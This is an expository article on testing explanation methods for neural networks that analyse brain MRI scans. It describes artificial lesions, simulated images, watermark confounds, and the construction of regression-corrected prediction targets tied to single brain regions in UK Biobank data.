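# Testing brain-image explanation methods with prediction targets of known location

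## Why an explanation of a brain scan needs a known answer

Neural networks can estimate a person's age, the size of a brain structure or the presence of a disease from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head, but they output only a number or a label. An explanation method takes a trained network and one scan and produces an attribution map, a coloured overlay meant to mark the parts of the brain that drove the prediction. Doctors want these maps so that they can check a network before they rely on it, and neuroscientists want them as clues to what ageing or illness does to the brain. Both uses depend on the map being right, but researchers can seldom check it because nobody knows beforehand which parts of the brain a network has learned to use.

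Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), a group working mainly in Berlin and Tübingen, proposed a way around this in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*. They left the scans unchanged and constructed the prediction target so that the information about it should lie in one region of their choosing. A map that highlights a different region is then suspect. The work continues in *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, a University of Tübingen project that runs to the end of 2028.

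### Scans, atlases and measurements

A structural MRI scan is a three-dimensional picture of anatomy made up of small boxes called voxels, each holding one brightness value. Siegel and colleagues took their scans from UK Biobank, a study of more than 500,000 British volunteers that began inviting 100,000 of them back for imaging in 2014. *Image processing and Quality Control for the first 10,000 brain imaging datasets* (Alfaro-Almagro, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) describes the two kinds of scan that matter here. A T1-weighted scan takes about five minutes, has voxels of one cubic millimetre and shows the shapes and volumes of the brain's tissues. A T2 FLAIR scan takes about six minutes and suppresses the signal from fluid, so fluid-filled spaces look dark and damaged patches of white matter stand out. The lateral ventricles, a pair of large fluid-filled chambers in the middle of the brain,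 are easy to see on either scan.

Heads differ in size, and people lie at slightly different angles in the scanner. Software therefore registers each scan to a standard template by shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing the whole image until it lines up as well as possible. The usual template is MNI152, an average of scans from 152 people. After registration, a given set of coordinates falls on roughly the same anatomy in everyone, though a single transformation of the whole head cannot match every fold of every brain.

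An atlas assigns voxels in the template's coordinates to named regions, such as the left hippocampus or a particular ridge of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. For one analysis, Siegel and colleagues combined the Destrieux atlas, which divides the cortex into ridges and grooves, with labels for deeper structures, for a total of 191 regions. When the scans and atlas share the same coordinates, a researcher can measure how much of a map's colour falls inside the hippocampus, or blank out the hippocampus in every scan.

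Standard software can also measure the regions, producing imaging-derived phenotypes (IDPs). Each IDP is a single number computed from a scan, such as the volume of the left hippocampus or the average thickness of one ridge of cortex. UK Biobank's processing software generates about 4,350 IDPs, according to Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues. IDPs are attractive prediction targets for testing explanation methods because each has an obvious anatomical location, although other parts of the scan may also contain information about it.

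### How a network turns a scan into a number

The networks are three-dimensional convolutional networks. The first layer slides many small cubes of weights, called filters, across the scan. At each position, it multiplies the brightness values by a filter's weights and adds up the results. Each filter produces a new volume with high values wherever a certain pattern occurs, perhaps an edge between fluid and tissue. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones at decreasing resolution, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Finally, the network condenses the remaining output into a list of features and predicts a weighted sum of them.

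Training sets the network's weights. Siegel and colleagues mostly used ResNet-50, a common design with fifty layers. They gave the network eight scans at a time, compared its predictions with the true values, and adjusted all the weights slightly to reduce the squared error. They repeated this 150,000 times for each network. The procedure doesn't specify which part of the scan to use, so the network can learn any pattern that lowers the error, wherever in the head it is.

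The usual measure of success is R², the share of a target's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value for person i, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the mean for everyone, and negative for anything worse. In the companion manuscript to their paper, Siegel and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 for a network that predicted the volume of the left hippocampus from whole scans. That is a good result, but it doesn't show which parts of the scan the network used.

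An attribution map is supposed to fill the gap. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, give the formal version. The network converts a scan x into a score S(x), and the method returns an array with the same dimensions as the scan, in which each voxel has a number for its contribution to that score. The simplest candidate for this number is the gradient ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score changes as the voxel gets brighter. But "contribution" can mean several things, and other methods compute other quantities:

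- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the scan many times over and averages the gradients.
- GradCAM combines the outputs of a late layer, using gradients as weights, and enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the scan.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the prediction and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every voxel has a share.

Popularity is a poor guide to which of these methods to believe. Bhati and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of medical scans, nearly all with networks that process a whole volume at once, and found GradCAM or a relative of it in 21 and LRP in five. Only four of the 32 measured the quality of the maps quantitatively. Siegel and colleagues counted the methods in two earlier surveys of brain imaging and found SmoothGrad named only once. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026), in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*,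 complain that researchers often pick a method without considering its caveats.

### One network, two opposite accounts

A case from multiple sclerosis (MS) shows how much can depend on the choice. A network trained on scans of healthy people can estimate a person's age from a scan, and this estimate is called brain age. The network tends to overestimate the age of patients with diseases that damage the brain. The common interpretation is that it treats the damage as a sign of ageing, and attribution maps seem a natural way to find out which damage has this effect. If the disease raises the estimate through changes in a region, that region should score higher in patients than in comparable healthy people.

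Siegel and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50 trained on the T2 scans of 26,686 people without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses. They applied it to 142 patients with MS and to controls matched on sex, age, education, household income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic background. For every scan, they computed a map with each explanation method and kept only the positive scores, which they took to mark features that raised the predicted age. They blurred each map with an 8 mm filter to reduce noise and scaled it to its own 99th percentile so that they could compare people. They then tested whether patients' and controls' scores differed at each voxel, adjusting for age and sex and correcting for the large number of comparisons.

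The methods disagreed about the lateral ventricles, which MS tends to enlarge. In maps from LRP, GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, the area around the ventricles scored higher in patients than in controls. In maps from SmoothGrad, DeepLift (which compares the scan with a reference image) and Input × Gradient (which multiplies each voxel's brightness by its gradient), the same area scored lower in patients. Someone who had run only LRP would have concluded that the network uses enlarged ventricles as a sign of age, while someone who had run only SmoothGrad would have concluded that it has learned to discount the ventricles in people with MS. Both conclusions are plausible. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the second could arise if the supposedly healthy people in the training set included some with undiagnosed or early MS.

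The split is unlikely to be an accident of training, because it appeared again when the researchers trained a second network with different random starting weights and a different order of training scans. The patterns were also similar when they used absolute scores instead of positive ones, and when they adjusted for the predicted age and for the gap between predicted and true age.

Siegel and colleagues hold that the two accounts cannot both be true. Taken literally, this is a little strong. Two methods that define importance differently could each be right about their own quantity, and because of the scaling, "lower" here means lower relative to the strongest scores in the same person's map. But different definitions do not explain the disagreement very well. Input × Gradient is equivalent to the most basic rule of LRP, as the researchers point out, yet its maps agreed with SmoothGrad's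 and contradicted those of the more elaborate LRP rules that people normally use. The two sets of maps would also lead a neurologist to conflicting conclusions, however the scores were calculated.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) warn against choosing whichever of two such maps fits clinical intuition, because this turns an audit into a search for confirmation. They recommend using quantitative validation data instead, but there is very little of it. They cite a count of 179 radiology studies that used explanation methods, only one of which applied a formal measure of explanation quality.

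### A wrong map, or a network that uses something else

If a map highlights a region that nobody expected, the method may have marked the wrong place, or the network may really use that region. A researcher cannot tell which from the map alone.

Siegel and colleagues use the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe that matters for memory, to illustrate the problem. A network could predict its volume from the hippocampus itself or from the ventricles. When the hippocampus shrinks, the neighbouring part of the ventricle, the temporal horn, expands into the space; *Cardiovascular risk and hippocampal-cognitive coupling in Alzheimer’s disease* bases a measure of hippocampal health on this relation. In *Lateral Ventricle Volumes Predict Hippocampal Volume and Cognition*, Chen, Doering and colleagues (2025) found a similar association for the lateral ventricles as a whole, using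 data from 518 participants in studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. People with larger ventricles had smaller hippocampi, and where the ventricles grew faster, the hippocampus also shrank faster. They add that the ventricles are bigger than the hippocampus and easier to outline reliably, even in low-resolution scans.

The same properties that make the ventricles convenient for a researcher could make them easy for a network to use, particularly one trained on few scans. The ventricles would then be a proxy, a feature that predicts the target only because it varies along with it. Overall brain size could also be a proxy. Chen and colleagues' result shows that the proxy exists, but a correlation across a cohort does not show how accurate a network could become by using it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a network might rely on the ventricles, but do not claim to have observed a particular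 network doing so.

This possibility alone invalidates the test. If the map colours the ventricles, it may be a faithful picture of a network that uses the proxy or a false picture of one that measures the hippocampus. Most people would immediately accept a map that colours the hippocampus, but it could be a false picture of a network that looks at the ventricles. Durak and colleagues call a map plausible when it matches what a clinician expects and faithful when it reflects the computation that the network actually performed. Nobody can tell by eye whether a plausible map is also faithful. Comparing the map with an expert's outline of the hippocampus only makes the check for plausibility more exact. Bhati and colleagues observe that such agreement does not establish that the network relied on that region.

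This problem recurs in recent studies. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared maps with experts' outlines of tumours. The share of colour that maps from GradCAM and related methods placed inside the tumour ranged from a quarter of the chance level to about six times the chance level. For some types of network, the maps often highlighted the border of the image. The paper warns against reading the maps as evidence that the networks base their decisions on tumour tissue. By the same logic, the maps are not evidence that the networks ignore it. In a useful check, the experimenters replaced the trained weights of deeper layers with random ones, and the maps changed a great deal, with correlations to the originals of 0.19 or less. The maps therefore depend on what the network has learned. This is necessary for a good explanation,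 but it doesn't show whether the maps highlight the right places.

*Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) tested five pretrained networks on scans of healthy people and of patients with dementia or Parkinson's disease. For the network with the best scores in all three groups, GradCAM produced a strong hotspot at one side edge of the image in nearly every type of scan. The network could be using a shortcut, an image feature that helps its predictions but has nothing to do with disease, or GradCAM could equally be at fault. The paper raises the possibility of a shortcut but notes that the maps cannot establish causality, so the reader cannot tell whether the network's scores depend on one.

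More maps of the same kind will not resolve such cases. Testers need a task in which they know where the information is before they compute a map, and in which the network cannot rely on a proxy. If the hippocampus were the only source of information about a target, a map that highlighted the ventricles would be hard to defend, although a region with no information of its own can sometimes help a network interpret another region. Age, diagnosis and ordinary hippocampal volume do not meet these requirements, so testers have to build a task that does.

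## Choosing what to construct: the image, the label or the target

To build a test with a known answer, researchers need images and something for a network to predict from them, and they can construct either. They can add artificial lesions to real scans, simulate the images from scratch, or keep real scans and make up the quantity the network has to predict. They can also keep both the scans and the prediction target real, and ask experts to outline what a correct map should highlight.

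Scans outlined by experts show real disease. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, nevertheless chose artificial lesions. An expert may overlook a feature that a network has discovered, and a map that correctly highlights it then counts as wrong. An expert may also outline tissue unrelated to the diagnosis, perhaps because earlier studies were small or because medical opinion has since changed. They give the example of protein plaques in dementia, whose causal role researchers now dispute. They still recommend experiments with expert-outlined scans to complement those with artificial lesions.

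### Adding lesions to real scans

Researchers know where artificial lesions are because they place them. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) used two classes of two-dimensional images. Each image in one class had two circular lesions, each ten pixels across, and images in the other class had none. The background was either a slice of a real scan from the Human Connectome Project, a collection of scans of healthy young adults, or Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture. The lesions were the same on both backgrounds. A convolutional network trained on 42,000 images correctly classified 98% of the test images with noise backgrounds and 94% of those with brain slices.

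Budding and colleagues then compared eight explanation methods and found that the background strongly affected their performance. Guided Backpropagation and two other methods mostly redrew the background instead of marking the lesions. The plain gradient did fairly well on both backgrounds. The basic form of LRP did well on brain slices but less well on noise, and PatternNet did better on noise. A ranking of methods on one kind of image therefore may not hold for another, even when the lesions are the same.

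In the images without lesions, several methods marked lesions that did not exist, mostly on the brain slices. It is hard to say how wrong this is, because a network can only establish that there are no lesions by checking everywhere, so no single place is the right one to highlight. Budding and colleagues could score only the images with lesions, and they suggested that future tests include lesions in both classes.

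Oliveira and colleagues did this. They took slices from 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37 and added three to five lesions to each slice, all round or all irregular, and the network had to tell which. They defined roundness by compactness, which compares a shape's area A with the area of a circle that has the same perimeter p:

compactness = 4πA / p²

A circle has a compactness of 1. The round lesions had values above 0.8 and the irregular ones below 0.4. Both kinds were whitish with softened edges, to imitate the patches of damaged white matter that become common with age.

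The network was VGG-16, an older convolutional design. To score a map, the researchers counted the lesion pixels in the image, took the same number of top-ranked pixels from the map, and computed the share of these that lay inside a lesion:

score = |Topₙ ∩ F| / |F|

F is the set of lesion pixels and n is their number, so a perfect map scores 1. The researchers computed the same score for maps from an untrained network with random weights and from two edge filters, which mark sharp changes in brightness without using a network. If an explanation method scores no better than an edge filter, its score is not evidence that it responds to what the network has learned.

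Almost all the trained networks exceeded 90% accuracy, and many of the maps looked good. But Oliveira and colleagues found large differences between methods, and individual maps ranged from very good to very poor, even though the researchers scored only the 2,371 test images that every network had classified correctly. Networks pretrained on brain slices also gave better maps than equally accurate networks pretrained on ordinary photographs.

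The known location of the lesions does not fully determine what a correct map looks like here. All the lesions in an image are of the same type, so a network could classify the image from one of them and ignore the others. The maps often left some lesions out. The score counts this as an error, but such a map could accurately show the lesions the network used. The task is also artificial, and the researchers concede that the distinction between round and irregular lesions has no physiological basis.

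### Simulating the images as well

A researcher who simulates the whole image knows where all the information is, including information that several classes share. *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2023) did this for functional MRI (fMRI), which measures brain activity instead of anatomy. The simulated images were 32 by 32 pixels and came in three classes, A, B and C. They showed small active squares on an inactive background, with random noise added. Each class had one active square of its own, two that it shared with one other class, and three that appeared in every class.

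The correct map for a class is its noise-free pattern minus the average of the three patterns. If active pixels have the value 1, the square that belongs only to A gets 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 in the map for A. A square shared by A and B gets 1/3, and one shared by B and C gets −2/3, since activity there is evidence against A. The squares common to all classes get 0. They are as bright as the others but useless for telling the classes apart, so any method that only highlights activity will wrongly mark them.

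Every model that McClure and colleagues trained classified the simulated test images perfectly, but the maps correlated with the correct answer to very different degrees. Some linear models produced good maps on the simulated images, but non-linear networks produced better ones on real fMRI data. The correct answer for the real data was only an estimate, but the change is still a reason not to choose a method for real brains based on its results on simulated images.

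### Real lesions and invented symptoms

Neurologists tried pairing real images with made-up labels well before anyone did this with neural networks. They infer what a brain region does from patients in whom it is damaged. If people with damage in a certain place tend to lose a certain ability, that place is presumably necessary for it. The standard statistical method tests each voxel separately for an association between damage and the deficit. Nobody could check the results, because the true location of the function was unknown.

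Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, checked the method with invented deficits. Using scans of 581 stroke patients, they picked a single voxel, declared it essential to an imaginary function, and labelled each patient "affected" if the stroke had damaged that voxel. Then they ran the standard analysis and measured how far the centre of the resulting cluster lay from the voxel they had picked. They repeated this for 90,469 voxels to map the method's errors across the brain.

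The errors were systematic because strokes follow the arteries. A blocked artery damages everything it supplies, so damage in one place regularly comes with damage in certain others. If an irrelevant area is hit in nearly the same way in every affected patient while the damage to the essential area varies, the irrelevant area can show the stronger association with the deficit. Adding patients does not correct the error, and a second study with similar patients will reproduce it. In a more realistic simulation, Mah and colleagues made a deficit likely whenever a stroke damaged at least a fifth of either of two areas on the surface of the brain. Most of the region that the analysis identified as critical lay outside both areas, and its centre was in a different lobe.

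Neurologists disagreed about what this meant. Sperber and Umarova stress in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology* (2024) that separate tests cannot represent the complicated interactions between brain regions. In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (2014), a reply to earlier critics, Nachev had mainly blamed the structure of the lesions. The single-voxel simulations support Nachev's view, because their imaginary function involved no interactions and the results were still displaced.

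Methods that consider the whole pattern of damage at once do better than methods that test each area separately. Zavaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, invented deficits for 581 stroke patients and compared two methods of each type. They measured error as the total that a method attributed to areas outside the true source. When a single area was responsible and the deficit grew with the damage, the errors were 87% and 91% for the methods that test areas separately, and 2% and 7% for the methods that consider the whole pattern. Invented deficits have become a standard way of comparing such methods. Pombo, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Variational Lesion-Deficit Mapping*, used them with 5,500 stroke images and found that a deep-learning approach outperformed the established methods.

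Computing a label from one region is not enough to confine the information about it to that region. In these studies, the label depended on one region by definition, but other regions also carried much of the information about it, since they tended to be damaged along with that region. This matters for testing explanations of neural networks, because a network trained to predict the invented deficit could have used those other regions as proxies.

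### What happens when the inserted object is conspicuous

Inserted lesions have their own weakness, as they are easy to see. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used photographs of cats and dogs to investigate how much this matters. They suspected that many explanation methods highlight whatever stands out in an image, whether or not the network has learned anything from it.

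They took 4,800 pictures of each animal and prepared three versions of the training data. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark covered a fixed spot in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so its presence was evidence for "dog". In the balanced version, the watermark appeared in half the pictures of each animal, so it was not evidence for either. The third version had no watermarks.

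The networks trained on the confounded version relied on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was 0.92 on pictures of the kind they had trained on but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained on the balanced version stayed at about 0.89 on every kind of test picture. If attribution maps reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should score much higher for the first group of networks than for the second.

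Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They applied five explanation methods and divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, broadly across all three groups of networks. They then calculated how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained. They did the same for an edge filter and for the picture's brightness values, neither of which involves a network.

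| Method | Explained by the watermark's presence in the test picture | Explained by whether it was informative or balanced in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |
| Edge filter | 39% | 0% |
| Raw brightness | 51% | 0% |

For a network trained on the confounded version, an empty spot where the watermark usually goes is evidence for "cat", just as a watermark is evidence for "dog". The spot should therefore score highly with or without a watermark, but without one it scored no higher than the rest of the picture.

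Clark and colleagues also reversed the encoding of brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. This doesn't change what a picture shows, and networks trained on the reversed pictures were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the score of its area instead of raising it, so these methods seem to depend heavily on the size of the numbers that encode the picture. With Deconvolution and LRP-αβ, the watermark still raised the score, as it did with the edge filter, so these two methods seem more sensitive to edges.

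A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and altered the brightness of the whole picture. All of the five methods except deconvolution assigned more importance to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

These results do not show that the maps are entirely independent of training. The difference between the confounded and balanced networks was small but consistent, and the watermark scored highest for networks trained without watermarks, so novelty may add to its effect. A balanced watermark can also be legitimately relevant to a network's prediction, because the network has to discount it to identify the animal underneath. Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with the methods' default settings, and did not include SmoothGrad or GradCAM. Still, someone who ran only the confounded version would have seen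 the watermark highlighted and concluded that the method had exposed the network's shortcut, whereas the other two versions show that the watermark would have been highlighted even without that shortcut.

The same reasoning applies to lesions in a brain scan. An artificial lesion is both the source of the information and one of the most conspicuous things in the image, so a method that only traces conspicuous structure can score well. Clark and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the lesion test by Oliveira and colleagues, point this out and call for tests in which the informative features blend into their surroundings.

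One way to do this is to generate better lesions. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of image generator to fill chosen boxes in healthy brain slices with lesions while leaving every pixel outside the boxes unchanged. Many of the results look natural, but the generators were trained on artificial lesions like those Oliveira and colleagues had used. The first generator mainly learned to draw lesions as bright, irregular patches, which are conspicuous even when their outlines look natural. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, its output was 41.69 from the slices with lesions it was supposed to resemble, almost the same distance as untouched healthy slices (41.75). The measure is a poor guide here because most of each image is unchanged background, but it provides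 no evidence of realism either.

### Keeping the scans fixed and changing the target

Siegel and colleagues, including Ritter and Haufe from the earlier lesion studies, avoid the problem by leaving the scans unaltered. They train one network to predict a quantity tied to the hippocampus, another to predict a quantity tied to a ridge of the cortex, and so on, all from the same scans. The correct map therefore differs between networks even when the scan, with all its conspicuous features, is the same.

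Suppose that a method only traces edges. In a test with inserted lesions, its map follows the lesion from image to image and looks right every time. With fixed scans, it produces the same map for a person whatever the network predicts, and this map cannot be right for all the targets. The limit is easy to calculate. Let sₖ be the share of a map's total score that falls inside the region for target k. If the K regions do not overlap, the shares of a single map cannot add up to more than 1:

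s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K ≤ 1

The average share over all targets is therefore at most 1/K. Siegel and colleagues used ten targets, so a method that ignores the network cannot average more than 10%, however well it picks out conspicuous structure.

The argument depends on having several targets. If the volume of the lateral ventricles were the only target, a method that only traces edges could score very well, because the ventricles are large and contrast sharply with the tissue around them. The argument also applies strictly only to methods that ignore the network altogether. A method that combines anatomical outlines with real information about the network will produce somewhat different maps for different targets, and its score will fall in proportion to how much of each map merely outlines the anatomy.

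Tests with inserted objects could achieve something similar by including decoys. If every scan contained two equally bright lesions and only one was informative, a method could no longer pass just by tracing bright patches. The shared squares of McClure and colleagues and the balanced watermark both work this way. But the tester has to design the decoys and make them as conspicuous as the informative object. In an unaltered scan, all the anatomy outside the target region already acts as a decoy.

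Siegel and colleagues have another reason for leaving the scans unaltered, which is to avoid two problems that editing can cause. A network trained on scans with inserted lesions learns to detect an artificial pattern, and it may do so in a way that has little in common with how a network measures subtle natural differences in anatomy. An explanation method could also react to a by-product of the editing.

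Correcting the target also makes it artificial. Neurologists can interpret the volume of the hippocampus, but a corrected target is what remains of that volume after regression has removed the variation shared with the rest of the brain. Siegel and colleagues call such targets abstract and say that their clinical meaning needs further investigation. Doctors mostly want to know about diagnoses, and a method that finds the right region for an abstract measurement may not do as well with a tumour. For lesion detection, an inserted lesion with a suitable decoy may be a more relevant test, even though it looks artificial.

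Constructed targets also require more computation. Each target needs its own network, and each network in the companion manuscript took about two days to train on a powerful graphics processor. Checking a target requires training another network on scans with the region blanked out.

The main disadvantage of a constructed target is that its location has to be proved, which is why this check is necessary. A researcher who inserts a lesion knows exactly which pixels it occupies. But the volume of the hippocampus has proxies elsewhere in the scan, as the invented deficits did. The correction has to remove what the target shares with those proxies without removing what is specific to the region.

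## Building a target that depends on one region

Measured hippocampal volume varies between people partly because of factors that also affect measurements of the rest of the brain, such as head size, age-related tissue loss and scanner effects. Siegel and colleagues remove these influences by regression. They predict the volume of each person's left hippocampus from measurements of other brain regions, subtract the prediction from the measured volume, and use the difference as the corrected target. A positive value means that the hippocampus is larger than predicted from the rest of that person's brain.

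### The ten targets and the measures used to correct them

Siegel and colleagues did this for ten IDPs. Six describe structures below the cortex:

- the average brightness, or mean intensity, of the right pallidum and of the left putamen, two clusters of nerve cells deep in the brain
- the volumes of the left hippocampus, the left caudate (another deep cluster), the left lateral ventricle and the brain stem.

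The other four describe ridges of the cortex:

- the average thickness of the right postcentral gyrus, which processes touch, and of the left short insular gyrus, which lies hidden inside a deep fold at the side of the brain
- the surface areas of the left gyrus rectus and the left orbital gyrus, both on the underside of the frontal lobe.

They wanted several kinds of measurement, regions with clear boundaries in standard atlases, and enough variation between people for a network to learn from.

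To correct the six subcortical targets, they used 99 measures from UK Biobank's segmentation of the deeper structures. For the four cortical targets, they used 444 measures based on the Destrieux atlas. UK Biobank lists 74 regions in each hemisphere for this atlas, so the 444 measures work out to three per region (thickness, area and volume).

They then removed every measure of the target region from the set. For the left hippocampus, this meant removing the volume and intensity of the hippocampus on both sides, which left 95 measures. If the left hippocampus stayed in, the regression would subtract the signal the target is supposed to keep. The right hippocampus must also be removed because it is so similar to the left that it could account for much of the left's variation.

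Leaving out the right hippocampus means the correction may not remove what the two hippocampi share, so the right one could still serve as a proxy for the left. It seems to have been a poor proxy, though, since the R² for this target fell to 0.04 when the researchers blanked out the target region.

### Condensing the measures into components

The measures in a set come in different units. According to UK Biobank, the intensity of the right pallidum averages about 99 arbitrary units, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The volume of the brain stem averages 21,786 cubic millimetres, with a standard deviation of 2,486, as UK Biobank also reports. In these units, the variance of the brain stem is more than two million times that of the pallidum, only because of how each is measured. Siegel and colleagues therefore standardised every measure by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

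z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

They then applied principal component analysis, which replaces a large set of overlapping measures with a series of new ones. Each new measure, or component, is a weighted sum of the old ones. If zᵢₘ is person i's standardised value on measure m, that person's score on component j is

pᵢⱼ = wⱼ₁zᵢ₁ + wⱼ₂zᵢ₂ + … + wⱼₘzᵢₘ

The analysis picks weights for the first component that make people's scores on it vary as much as possible, with the squared weights fixed to add up to 1. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. There cannot be more components than measures.

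If many measures rise and fall together, the first few components capture most of their shared variation. In a set of brain volumes, the first component will probably resemble overall brain size, because people with a large thalamus tend to have a large putamen too. But the analysis only finds patterns of variation, and any name for a component is the researcher's interpretation.

The last step is an ordinary linear regression of the raw measure y on the first k components. The corrected target c is what the regression leaves over:

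cᵢ = yᵢ − (b₀ + b₁pᵢ₁ + b₂pᵢ₂ + … + bₖpᵢₖ)

The coefficients b minimize the sum of the squared leftovers, so the corrected target has no correlation with any of the k components among the people in the regression. It can still be related to the rest of the brain, because a linear regression can leave curved relations and relations to anything in the scan that the measures in the set do not describe.

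### A worked example

Suppose there are four people and only two other measures, the standardised volumes of the thalamus and the putamen. With two positively correlated measures, the first component always weights them equally, so it is their average, apart from a scaling factor that does not affect the regression. Here it captures 64% of the variance in the two measures.

| Person | Thalamus | Putamen | First component | Hippocampus (ml) | Predicted (ml) | Corrected target (ml) |
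|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.2 | −1.4 | −0.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | +0.2 |
| D | −1.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.2 |

The regression line is 4.0 + 0.5 × component. C has a smaller hippocampus than B but a higher corrected value, because C's thalamus and putamen are also small. A network that measured only the thalamus and putamen could explain 86% of the variance in raw hippocampal volume. It could not explain as much of the variance in the corrected target from the average of those two regions, because A and B have the same average but opposite corrected values.

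The second component is half the difference between the two measures, which is 0.6 for A and C and −0.6 for B and D. If the regression also includes this component, the corrected values shrink to −0.05, +0.05, +0.05 and −0.05. Only about 1% of the original variance is left, and the order of the four people has changed again. The number of components therefore affects both what the target means and how much of its variance remains.

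### How many components to remove

If k is too small, the target still shares variation with the rest of the brain, so a network can use proxies in other regions to predict it, just as it could with the raw volume.

If k is too large, the regression removes variation that belongs to the region itself. In the example, this happens partly by chance, because two components can fit four people rather well. Chance matters much less with UK Biobank's 45,000 people, but neighbouring regions can also contain real information about the target. For example, if the software draws the border of a cortical ridge slightly too far out, the ridge gains area and its neighbour loses some. A regression with enough components can use this relationship to subtract part of the target's own signal. As k grows, more of the remainder may be measurement error, which a network cannot learn to predict from the scan.

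Total volumes could make this worse. UK Biobank's segmentation also produces a total for subcortical grey matter, which averages 54.4 ml according to UK Biobank. This total includes the hippocampi, so subtracting the other parts from it recovers their combined volume. Siegel and colleagues write that they removed all measures related to the target region, but they give only the hippocampus's own volumes and intensities as an example. If the totals stayed in, they would do little harm at small k, because a total mostly reflects overall size. A large k would be riskier because it includes the late components, which would carry the slight difference between the total and its other parts.

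Siegel and colleagues chose k by eye. They increased it from zero in steps of five, or in steps of one for the intensity targets while they were developing the method. At each step, they mapped how strongly each voxel's brightness correlated with the corrected target, and they picked the k at which the correlations looked most confined to the target region. For the right pallidum, the raw measure correlated with voxels all over the brain. Removing three components partly contracted the pattern, and removing 15 confined it closely to the pallidum.

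They acknowledge that this is subjective and suggest that a numerical criterion could replace it. Two researchers could easily stop at different points and produce different targets with the same name. An obvious criterion would be the smallest k at which a network can no longer predict the target without the region, but this would take a lot of computation because each candidate k would need its own network.

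### What the correction achieved

The companion manuscript gives the following results. R² is for networks given the whole brain as input. The last two columns give the share of all significantly correlated voxels that lay inside the target region's mask.

| Target | Components removed | R², raw | R², corrected | Share inside, raw | Share inside, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity (right) | 175 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
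| Putamen intensity (left) | 120 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| Hippocampus volume (left) | 145 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Caudate volume (left) | 125 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Lateral ventricle volume (left) | 55 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Brain stem volume | 15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness (right) | 100 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Short insular gyrus thickness (left) | 325 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
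| Gyrus rectus area (left) | 425 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Orbital gyrus area (left) | 145 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.96 |

The networks could still learn all ten targets, which was essential because there is no point in explaining a network that has learned nothing. They did much better on the subcortical targets than on the cortical ones, which Siegel and colleagues attribute to noisier measurements of the cortex. For the short insular gyrus, the network explained only 27% of the variance.

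The two R² columns are not strictly comparable. The raw figures come from the validation set, which the researchers also used to tune the training, while the corrected figures come from a separate test set. More importantly, R² is the share of the target's variance that the model explains, and the correction changes that variance. An R² of 0.72 for the corrected hippocampus means the model explains 72% of the variance left after the regression, and that remainder could be most of the original variance or a small part of it. The corrected targets' standard deviations would show how much remains, but the manuscript does not include the table that Siegel and colleagues say lists them.

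The pallidum is the only target that became easier to predict. The regression may have removed variation that the software's intensity measurements share but that a network cannot easily predict from the scan. The difference between the validation and test sets may also have contributed.

### What the voxel correlations can show

For the correlation maps, Siegel and colleagues used 5,000 scans at half resolution, blurred slightly to reduce noise. They tested whether each voxel's brightness correlated with the target, using a threshold adjusted for the large number of tests. The share in the table is the fraction of significant voxels that lie inside the mask.

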